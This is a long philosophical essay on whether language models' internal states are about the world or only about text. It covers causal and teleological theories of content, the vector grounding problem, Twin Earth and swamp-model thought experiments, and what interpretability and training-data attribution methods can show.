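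The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has the particular content it has. Much of the evidence about language models helps to show that their states have some content, but the causal-relation problem is mostly about which content they have.

### Three theories and how they allow for error

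On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Cats cause Joan's thoughts about cats, so those thoughts are about cats. But suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. A fox has caused the state too, so the state must mean *a cat or a small fox*, and Joan's thought is true. If this theory were right, nobody could make a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and most later causal theories are attempts to solve it.

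Fred Dretske started from information, which he defined in terms of probability. In the version he used for his later theory, a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if:

*C obtains, and P(C | R) = 1, given certain background conditions.*

A doorbell's ringing indicates that somebody is pressing the button, provided the wiring is sound. Indication can't be the same thing as content, because content can be false and a state can only indicate what is actually the case. In 1981 Dretske made room for error by appealing to a learning period. On his account, a state means whatever it carried information about while the thinker was learning to use it, and anything else that sets it off later does so by mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that if the learner had met a fox on the last day of training, the fox would have set off the "dog" state too, so we could just as well say that the learner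 had learned *dog or fox*. By 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error because a state can fail to perform its function, as a stuck fuel gauge does.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, needs no learning period and no functions. Slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a state S means *dog* if:

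1. It is a law that dogs cause S.
2. Anything else that causes S does so only because dogs cause it, while dogs would cause S even if those other things didn't.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

Foxes cause S only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing S, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause S if nobody mistook a fox for a dog. So the thinker makes an error when a fox causes S. The theory struggles with Twin Earth, the externalists' standard example. XYZ would cause Oscar's "water" state just as H₂O does, and anything that broke one link would break the other. Neither link depends asymmetrically on the other, so on this theory the state can't mean H₂O.

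On Ruth Millikan's teleological account, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. The function of hearts is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Millikan also distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys that call out and others that respond. The responding monkeys' behaviour determines what the call means. If they climb trees, and climbing has helped their ancestors survive when a leopard was near, the call means that a leopard is near. A call made when no leopard is near is false, even if false alarms are common.

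According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to this approach is that functions are indeterminate. A frog snaps at little black things that fly past, which are usually flies. The internal state that triggers the snap might mean *fly*, *food* or *little black thing*. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in ruling out *little black thing*, but not *fly* or *food*, since frogs kept the habit of snapping only because the things they caught were flies, or were nutritious.

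### Water or the word "water"

When somebody sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the nerves and the brain. Every stage helps to cause the resulting state, so a causal theory faces the distance problem of explaining why the state is about the dog and not the retinal image. For a language model, the chain runs from water to the people who drink and boil it, then to what they write, to tokens, and finally to activations. If the model learns and works only from text, then text is always the last thing outside the model to affect it, and its state could be about water or about the word "water" and the words it tends to appear with.

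A small calculation shows why correlation doesn't help. Suppose that a text reports whether some fact holds and is right 90% of the time. A state in the model has two settings, on and off, and matches the text 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the state matches the world when both links are right or when both are wrong:

*0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86*

The state matches the text 95% of the time but the world only 86% of the time. If a state were about whatever it correlated with best, this one would be about the text. More generally, if the world affects the state only through the text, the state can't carry more information about the world than about the text. This follows from the data processing inequality, I(world; state) ≤ I(text; state), where I is mutual information.

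A model can do better than this by combining sources. If three independent reports are each right 90% of the time and a state always follows the majority, the state matches the world 97.2% of the time, any one report 91% of the time, and the majority of the reports every time. A model can therefore be more accurate than its typical source even though its state still correlates more strongly with the text as a whole than with the world.

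States that respond to single words are less reliable guides to what was around the writer. As Williams points out, people often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so a state that responds to "coconut" is a poor guide to whether there was a coconut near the writer.

Under Dretske's strict definition, the state in the 90% example carries information about neither the text nor the world, since neither probability is 1. If we relax the definition so that a state carries information about whatever it makes more probable, the state carries information about both, and the definition doesn't tell us which one the state is about.

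Fodor's theory suggests that the model's state is about the text rather than water. Suppose English speakers agreed tomorrow to call water "blick". The word "water" would still produce the state in a model that had already been trained, but water would no longer produce it through that word. The link from water to the state depends on the link from the word to the state, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gets the same result for dogs and retinal images by assuming that a single kind of image carries the whole connection, which it describes as unrealistic. The assumption is more realistic for a text-only model, because everything reaches the model as tokens. Still, people also write about water using "H₂O", "rain" and "the sea". If each of these can produce the state independently, no single link supports all the others, and on Fodor's theory the state means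 nothing.

Teleological theories offer the best way to explain how a model's states could be about more than text. If some rabbits survived because their neurons responded to dogs, the response helped because dogs eat rabbits, so these theories can treat the neurons' activity as being about dogs rather than retinal images. Similarly, a model's state could be about water if something about water, and not just about the word, explained why training produced and kept the state.

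### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up one string of characters and find more strings, without ever learning what any of them stood for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend the question to language models, asking whether their internal vectors, or lists of numbers, can be about things in the world independently of any interpreter. They don't claim that a model whose vectors were about the world would understand or know anything.

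Harnad thought that connecting symbols to sensory representations would solve the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation to another, and does not explain how the sensory representation comes to be about the world. They instead require that a state carry information about something in the world and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

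Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information requirement is easy to meet, because people write about the world they live in and their text carries information about it. The causal chain from the world to the model is indirect, but so is the chain that connects most of us with enriched uranium, which we have only heard about. The history requirement is harder to meet, because they admit that the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, which concerns only language. But they argue that training can also give a model's states further functions that involve the world, and they describe two ways this could happen.

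The more straightforward way is preference tuning, the later stage of training in which people judge which of two answers is better. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers purely on factual accuracy. The states that survive this process do so because they help the model give true answers, so they have the function of tracking the facts. The model can still get things wrong, because a state can fail to perform its function.

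Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text, is sometimes enough by itself for the model's internal states to be about the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, which seems to keep track of the pieces on the board. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they describe this part of the argument as more tentative, and as most plausible in domains with strict formal rules.

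Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states have content, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content does not depend on how impressive the system is. Some very simple animals have states with content. The reply seems right, although it means that two models with nearly the same abilities could differ completely in what their states are about.

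Their view implies that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. A text-only model can qualify through preference tuning. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, suggests that images aren't sufficient, because its training rewarded only the matching. SayCan suggests the same about bodies. It uses a language model to break an instruction into steps, which a robot carries out. But nobody retrained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements didn't change what the model's states were about. Newer robot models, by contrast, learn from combinations of images, instructions and movements, so training may preserve some of their states because those states help the robot do its task.

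The verdict on SayCan is convincing, but the one on CLIP is less so. If tracking the board is a good way to predict Othello moves, then tracking dogs is presumably a good way to match photographs of dogs with the right captions.

### What training rewards

For each token in the training text, the loss, or penalty, in pre-training is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Truth doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that nine out of ten texts complete a sentence correctly and the tenth makes a mistake, and that nothing earlier in the texts shows which is which. If the model gives the correct completion probability *p* and the mistaken one the rest, its average loss is:

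*−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)*

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when *p* = 0.9. A model that was 99% sure of the truth would have a loss of about 0.47. So pre-training penalises a model for being surer of the truth than the share of writers who got it right. If most writers were wrong, it would reward the model for preferring their mistake.

Williams gives a similar example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but its answer would still be the best available prediction of what people write, so pre-training would not penalize the mistake. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, while one tuned on human feedback can also have the task of producing true answers.

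Even so, a model might track the world to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Williams imagines a model imitating somebody who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it might rely on which country and city names tend to occur together, without ever representing the real capitals. The two strategies differ in cases like Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more.

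The Othello example doesn't show which strategy models use on ordinary text. A list of Othello moves fixes the position of every piece, so it can't be wrong about the board in the way a newspaper report can be wrong about an election. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. A program could also generate the lists without any board existing, and a model trained on them would turn out the same.

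Preference tuning avoids some of these difficulties but has its own distance problem. The judges reward what they think is true. If they all share a false belief, training will favour answers that agree with it, which suggests that the surviving states track the judges' opinions. Someone who accepts the argument from preference tuning can reply, as Williams does about the frog, that the judges rewarded "Warsaw" because they believed it was the capital, and that they believed this because Warsaw was the capital. This reply is plausible where the judges know the subject or look things up, but less plausible where they go by what sounds right. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the tuning emphasised accuracy.

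Even if training did select some of a model's states for tracking a liquid, the twin models' states might not be about different liquids. If people on Earth tuned their model to say that water puts out fires, they did so because H₂O puts out fires, and people on Twin Earth did the same because XYZ does. But the same explanation could cover both histories: the local liquid puts out fires, whatever it is made of. A similar argument has been made about the rabbits, whose neurons helped them avoid dogs only because dogs are predators, so perhaps the neurons mean *predator*. If functions are no more specific than this, both twins' states might mean something like *the liquid that puts out fires*. A teleological theory may need to add Putnam's idea that water is whatever is the same liquid as the local samples in order to get H₂O for one twin and XYZ for the other.

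### Several theories at once

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of content, so Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against five conditions drawn from different theories. They argue that models meet all five.

| Condition on an internal state | Where it comes from | Why Goldstein and Levinstein think models meet it |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Dretske and others | Simple classifiers can read facts off a model's activations |
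| It affects behaviour | Fodor | Editing the activations changes the output in the expected way |
| It takes part in recognisable reasoning | Fodor | Models seem to build internal models of games and other hidden processes |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Structural theories | The relations among states for colour words resemble those among the colours |
| It results from selection | Millikan and others | Training keeps the weights that reduce the loss |

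One reply to the objection that cats don't directly cause a model's "cat" states is that cats cause text about cats, and the text causes the states. Another is that a state needn't be an effect of what it represents. For example, a barometer reading can represent a coming storm without the storm causing it, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

Goldstein and Levinstein qualify this, noting that models do badly on some tests of whether their internal maps are coherent and that even a Roomba robot vacuum may satisfy some of the conditions to some degree. They also leave open whether models act in the organised way that beliefs and desires require. The attitude condition on knowledge would therefore be unsettled even if models met every condition in the table.

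Goldstein and Levinstein's argument is stronger on whether a model's states have content than on what that content is. A state that carries information about the world usually carries at least as much about text. Williams notes that the patterns in how people use colour words resemble the relations among colours, so a model that had learned only those patterns would show the same resemblance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a mapping between internal states and the world doesn't show that a model represents the world. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several things could share one structure. And if the function of a model's weights is to reduce the loss, as they say, the most direct description of that function is predicting text.

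In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks the whole debate oversimplifies reference through "referential atomism", the habit of treating reference as a line from one word or state to one thing. Someone who hears "Paris" may think of the Louvre, the Olympics or a childhood holiday, but none of these makes the word refer to the city. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a *referential profile*, an organised set of ways people describe a thing, tell it apart from others, draw conclusions about it and correct mistakes. On this view, a language model picks up such profiles from text as numerical relations, and its reference, if it has any, derives from the people who wrote the text.

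This correction is useful because a model's activations for "Paris" vary with the rest of the sentence, so it may be a mistake to look for a single state about Paris. But a profile can't replace the link to the world, because the twin models would have exactly the same profile for "water". Rhee accepts that a chain of past uses connects a word with its referent, and offers profiles as an account of how a model uses this connection. The difference between the twins therefore still lies in their histories.

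### A model made by lightning

Critics of theories that rely on history often bring up the imaginary replica of Davidson that lightning creates in a swamp. Wheeler applies the story to language models, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière. Suppose engineers train one model in the normal way, then set up a second with random weights, and by an extremely unlikely coincidence every weight matches the first model's. The second model gives the same answers as the first, although it hasn't learned from any text.

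Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the second model's states are about nothing. No causal chain connects them with Paris or water. And since nothing selected them, they have no functions, so there is no objective basis for counting some outputs as successes and others as failures. In another version, the second model goes through pre-training only, then gets by luck the weights that the first model got from preference tuning. Its states then have only whatever content pre-training can provide. What a model's states are about therefore depends on how the model got its weights, even when the weights are identical.

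*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the opposite intuition, that a swamp creature's states obviously have content and that any theory which denies this is wrong. It is easy to feel this intuition about the swamp model, because it would be just as useful as the original. It would say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and it would do well on a test of reliability, since it would answer most such questions correctly. But if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the swamp model doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France, because it has no state about Paris.

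Teleological theorists can soften this verdict by allowing a swamp system to acquire content quickly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that such a system's states can come to represent things once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. But the swamp model already gives good answers, so feedback would hardly change its weights. Oddly, its states would go from being about nothing to being about Paris with almost no internal change. A defender could reply that selection also preserves what is already there, as natural selection does when it weeds out harmful mutations.

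The developers of an actual chatbot know that it isn't a swamp model, because they trained it. They may also have records of the text they used and the answers they rewarded, but those records don't show whether a particular state survived training because it tracked water or because it tracked the word "water". To find out, researchers would also have to look at what the state does inside the model.

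## What interpretability can show about the causal link

Interpretability researchers study how a trained model produces its answers by examining and changing the numbers inside it. They can record every activation and alter any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. When a model answers a question about water, the path from the water to the answer has four stages:

1. World to text: water boils at 100°C, people measure this, and somebody writes it down.
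2. Text to state: the word "water" in a text puts the model into a certain internal state.
3. State to further states: that state affects later ones, such as a state that combines water with boiling.
4. State to output: the later states raise the probability of the token "100".

Training text determines the model's weights, and the user's prompt then determines its activations. Interpretability methods usually start from finished weights, so they test how a prompt affects an internal state, but not which training documents made the model respond that way.

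| Method | World to text | Text to state | State to further states | State to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: train a classifier to read a property off the activations | No | Yes | No | No |
| Activation patching: copy a state from one run of the model into another | No | Partly, since the two runs usually have different inputs | Yes, if researchers follow the effect through later states | Yes |
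| Sparse autoencoder: break activations up into simpler features | No | Yes, by finding the inputs that activate a feature | No | Only if researchers also change the feature |
| Attribution graph: map how features influence one another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods tests the link from world to text, because every experiment begins after the input has reached the computer.

### Probes

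To train a probe, researchers run many texts through a model and record the activations *h* for each. They label a text 1 if it has the property they are interested in and 0 if it doesn't. The usual kind of probe then computes

*ŷ = σ(w · h + b)*

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until ŷ is as close as possible to the labels. If the probe also gets new texts right, the activations carry information about the property. This makes probing a natural test for theories that tie content to information, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out.

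Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on 17 philosophical puzzles, such as "This sentence is false" and a claim that a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each puzzle appeared in four wordings, alongside a similar statement that made sense, for a total of 85 prompts. Probes had to tell sense from nonsense for puzzles they hadn't been trained on. At layer 18 of the model's 34, they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used only the length or the wording of the statement got no higher than 0.54. When asked to choose among four labels, the model itself was right only 55.3% of the time and called most of the prompts paradoxes.

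Lee cautions that the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and that the dataset imposes the categories. We add that no figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, so the probe's success with that sentence can't depend on a causal link to such a figure.

Labels were easier to get when researchers probed a model trained on Othello moves, since the moves fix the position of every tile. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who trains a probe must already know the truth about the subject, which is possible for a board game but much harder for realistic topics. Besides probing the model, the Othello researchers changed activations that stood for a black tile on square e4 so that they stood for a white one. The model then chose moves better suited to a white tile, which is evidence about the link from state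 to output.

### Activation patching

Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, first had to find out where to make the edit. They used a form of activation patching that compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, researchers scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer answers "Paris".
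3. In the patched run, they scramble the same activations but restore one internal state *h* to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of *h* is the amount by which restoring it brings back the answer:

*IE(h) = P("Paris" in the patched run) − P("Paris" in the corrupted run)*

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.40. Researchers average this over many prompts. States just before the output had large effects, as expected, but so did certain states in a middle layer, and the researchers chose that layer to edit. Chalmers adds that the edit worked in only one direction. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

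Patching and editing show how a state affects the model's answers. They would presumably work as well for a fictional tower, which suggests that they can't show whether the real tower in Paris helped cause that state.

A more recent study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), did use made-up things. The researchers wrote short stories in which two characters working in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, then asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct what one of the characters believes a container holds. When the characters were unaware of each other's actions, the model answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, and the researchers analysed only those.

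The researchers proposed that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When the question comes, the model uses the marks for the character and the container to find the mark for the right drink, then uses that mark to find the drink itself. They call each of these two searches a lookback.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of stories. Suppose the first story mentions coffee and beer, and the right answer is coffee, while the right answer to the second story is tea. They copied the state at the last token from the second run into the first. If that state contained the drink itself, the answer should change from coffee to tea. If it contained only a mark indicating which drink to look up, the answer should change to beer, which is the right answer to neither story. In 80 such pairs, states from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer" almost every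 time, while states after layer 56 produced "tea". So the model seems to look up the drink between layers 52 and 56.

This is strong evidence about the causal link from text to output, because the researchers predicted a surprising answer and got it. But the restaurant and the drinks were made up, so the experiment worked without any link from those drinks to the text. The model's state may still be about tea in general, since real tea influenced the training text. Patching can't confirm this, because it would give the same results in a twin model.

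### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations while keeping all but a few of its own units switched off, so that each unit tends to respond to one kind of input. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained one on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to correspond to something people could recognise, though Claude itself interpreted them.

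Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Templeton and colleagues tested a unit in Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The unit responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text in several languages and to pictures. It responded most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, and at most weakly to similar things, which suggests that it wasn't a unit for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the unit's activity at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

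Beckmann and Queloz raise an objection to treating such a unit as a representation. Any system that learns to predict text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so a correlation doesn't show that a unit is about the bridge. They think the last experiment partly answers this objection, because it shows that the unit affects what the model writes. The experiment does rule out the unit being an idle by-product.

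Attribution graphs connect such features. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers make them. Researchers replace parts of a model with networks that imitate those parts using far fewer active units, then trace how features that respond to the prompt influence later features, and how those later features change the probability of each possible next token. In one experiment, researchers traced the features involved when a model writes a rhyming couplet. A graph can cover the whole path from text to output, but it describes a simplified copy of the model, so researchers still have to check it by changing states in the original.

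### The same probe in two laboratories

Suppose a laboratory on Earth trains a probe on the Earth twin, the model that learned from writing about H₂O. The staff run 1,000 sentences through the model and record the activations. They label a sentence 1 if it is about water and 0 if it isn't. A laboratory on Twin Earth runs the same 1,000 strings of letters through its own model. Its staff label sentences about XYZ 1, and these are the same strings that the staff on Earth labelled 1.

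Since the twins' activations match, both laboratories have the same 1,000 lists of numbers, labelled with the same ones and zeros. If they use the same training procedure, they will get the same *w* and the same *b*. One laboratory calls its classifier a water probe and the other calls its classifier an XYZ probe, but nothing in the classifier is a reason to prefer either name.

If models inherit content from their training text, each laboratory has labelled its probe correctly. But the staff know which label to use because they know which liquid the writers of the text drank, and the probe added nothing to that knowledge.

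The twins will also have the same indirect effects, autoencoder units and attribution graphs. An autoencoder can be trained without labels, but somebody still has to look at what activates a unit and decide to call it "Golden Gate Bridge".

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents. They criticize researchers for using the word "feature" for both. The two laboratories have found the same vehicle, but if externalism is right, its content differs between the two models.

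Real experiments have a milder version of the problem. Friedman and Duede note that a probe trained to detect true statements may be detecting statements that experts widely believe. Researchers got very different results from the Othello model depending on whether they labelled the tiles by colour or by whose turn it was. In such cases they can look for inputs on which the rival labels disagree, such as a statement that experts believed but that turned out to be false. No such input exists for the twins, because both laboratories assign the same 1 or 0 to every string.

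### One person with two names, two places with one name

Interpretability can still rule out many other hypotheses about what a state is about. For example, a state that responds to "water" might be about the word rather than the liquid, but this is less plausible if very different words and languages produce the same state, as they do for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, looked for something similar with people's names. They took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each pairing a person's usual name with another of their names, such as a pseudonym or birth name. They wrote the names in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, and asked models whether both names belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5%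 in Devanagari. It almost never matched names that belonged to different people.

The model's activations contained more information than its answers suggested. A probe trained only on names in Latin letters reached a balanced accuracy of 0.925 on names in Devanagari. A classifier that just compared spellings did equally well at first, but when the researchers made the non-matching names more similar to each other, the probe scored 0.908 and the spelling classifier 0.796.

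They then copied states from runs with Latin names into runs with Devanagari names. Patching both names and the question mark in layers 12 to 17 corrected half of the wrong answers in Marathi and 71% of those in English, though they had only 12 Marathi and 24 English pairs to test. So some states from runs with Latin names can also work in runs with Devanagari names. It is less clear that the model has one state for each person. Applying the same change to every pair, regardless of whose names were in it, raised the model's Marathi score from 6.5% to 33.5%. Much of that gain came from making the model more likely to answer yes.

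*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), also looks at the opposite case, in which different things share a name. The researchers used sentences from a dataset that records what each name stands for, and checked whether a model's activations for each thing formed a separate group. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names. In Llama-2 7B, the activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at the start but had separated by layer 8. For different names of the same thing, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, and did worse when the names had little in common.

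This kind of evidence could help with Green's example of the two Aristotles. If a model writes an ambiguous sentence about "Aristotle", researchers could check whether its state is closer to those it has when writing about the philosopher or to those it has when writing about the shipping magnate. But they can do this only because other sentences make clear which man is meant. The twins' training text contains no such sentences for H₂O and XYZ.

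Most of these experiments used models with public weights, which are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Better models may well distinguish people and places more cleanly, but the argument about the twins doesn't depend on how good a model is.

### Harding's three criteria

Researchers who find a state that carries information about something must still decide whether the state represents it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, the model must use this information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding turns each criterion into an experiment.

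For information, the test is a successful probe. If *Z* is the property, the information that the activations carry about it is

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss. If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

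To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers disturb its activations so that probes for that property give less certain results, while probes for other properties give roughly the same results. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it gives each 50% after the change, it was probably using the information that "man" is singular. If it switches to "was" instead, the researchers have disturbed something else.

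The test for misrepresentation works in the other direction. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. They can adjust the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, its original state misrepresented the word.

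Others doubt that the third criterion is needed. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out conditions on belief-like states and call the criterion redundant for their purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, and objects that Harding's criteria make representation depend on a particular task, which limits what claims about representation can explain. The criterion still seems useful for questions about content, because a state that could never be wrong would have the disjunction problem.

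Still, whether a state is wrong depends on what it is supposed to represent. In Harding's experiments, the researchers supply the correct label. This does little harm when the label is "noun", because anyone who knows English can check it against the sentence. But a traveller might bring a bottle of XYZ to Earth and write "there is water in this bottle". If the Earth model has a state that represents water as being in the bottle, that state is wrong. On Twin Earth, the other model could process the same sentence about a similar bottle and be right. The two models' activations would be identical, and no adjustment would improve one model's output and not the other's. Harding deliberately avoids this problem by stipulating the task and using examples about the properties of words.

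### Two objections to looking inside

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that interpretability methods can't discover a model's mental states. They think that ChatGPT believes things and that Claude reasons, but that the evidence for this is what the models say and do. In their view, finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a model has a mental state.

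To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the rules of syntax, as followers of Noam Chomsky might expect. When she talks, she usually produces sentences by quick shortcuts, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever say that she is following the rules, even though a scan of her brain while she was talking would show only the shortcuts. They add that a linguist who corrected her, or the habits of her community, could do the module's job from outside her head.

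This is a good reason not to conclude that a model isn't reasoning just because nobody has found the steps, but a weaker reason to ignore what researchers do find. Someone who studied how the speaker's shortcuts developed, as well as how she used them, would have a good chance of discovering the module or the linguist.

Cappelen and Dever's argument that finding a representation isn't sufficient is about how researchers label what they find. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates a unit in a network that recognises animals, and decide that it looks like a dog's snout. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only a pattern of pixels and that the researchers supplied the description. They also imagine discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever you think about Aristotle. This wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

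Harding's criterion of use rules out the Argentina label. Nothing in your brain responds to the shape the neurons make, so moving them while keeping their connections would make no difference to your thoughts. Researchers can also test the snout label by checking whether the unit responds to dogs photographed from behind, and whether switching it off makes the network worse at recognising dogs. Such tests eliminate many bad labels, but they can't eliminate one like "snout of a Twin Earth animal that looks exactly like a dog", and to that extent Cappelen and Dever are right. They also allow that interpretability results, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content.

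Friedman and Duede object that interpretability doesn't pay enough attention to behaviour. One of their examples is the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it as good enough to act on. A cautious traveller may plan for a late train without believing it will be late. A probe could easily respond to both states. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to vary only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study how models behave when the prompts, earlier conversation, training and available tools vary.

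Williams and colleagues argue against the idea that researchers must choose between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Patching already measures how a state affects the model's behaviour, and careful studies of when a model succeeds or fails can suggest which mechanism to look for. Friedman and Duede could accept most of this, since they don't want researchers to give up interpretability, but they would still disagree with Williams and colleagues about which kind of work should lead.

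Their proposal would help to settle whether a model believes what it writes. It would help less to settle what the belief is about, because the twins' answers would match however the conversation was varied, unless the models had tools. If each twin could run a chemical test on the local liquid, for example, the results would differ, and so would the models' answers.

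## Tracing a model's answers back to its training data

Probes and patching study a finished model, while training data attribution methods estimate which training documents a model's output depends on. If a model says that an obscure poet spoke Dutch, these methods should identify the documents behind that answer. A historian could then ask who wrote them and how the writers knew.

### Training again without a document

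The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train a second model on everything except that document and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Many other methods are designed to estimate this difference with less computation.

One extra training run per document isn't enough because, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, training on the same data can produce different models. The starting weights and the order of the documents are partly random. In a test that *LoRIF* (2026) describes, researchers removed 50 passages one at a time from a set of 1,024 and repeated this with 50 random seeds. That took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs, for a very small model and a tiny training set. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the attributions by retraining took about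 5,700 GPU-hours.

The randomness also makes it unclear what the experiment measures. According to *MAGIC* (2025), most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one particular model would have turned out with different data. *MAGIC* proposes fixing the random choices so that only the data can make a difference, but this is hard to do. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues got different results even when they started from the same weights and used the same documents in the same order, which they blame on noise from spreading the work across many processors.

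Redundancy is a more basic problem. If ten thousand pages say that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, even if the model's answer depends on them collectively. Researchers therefore remove whole groups of documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), an early experiment of this kind, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of trivia questions and trained a new model. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

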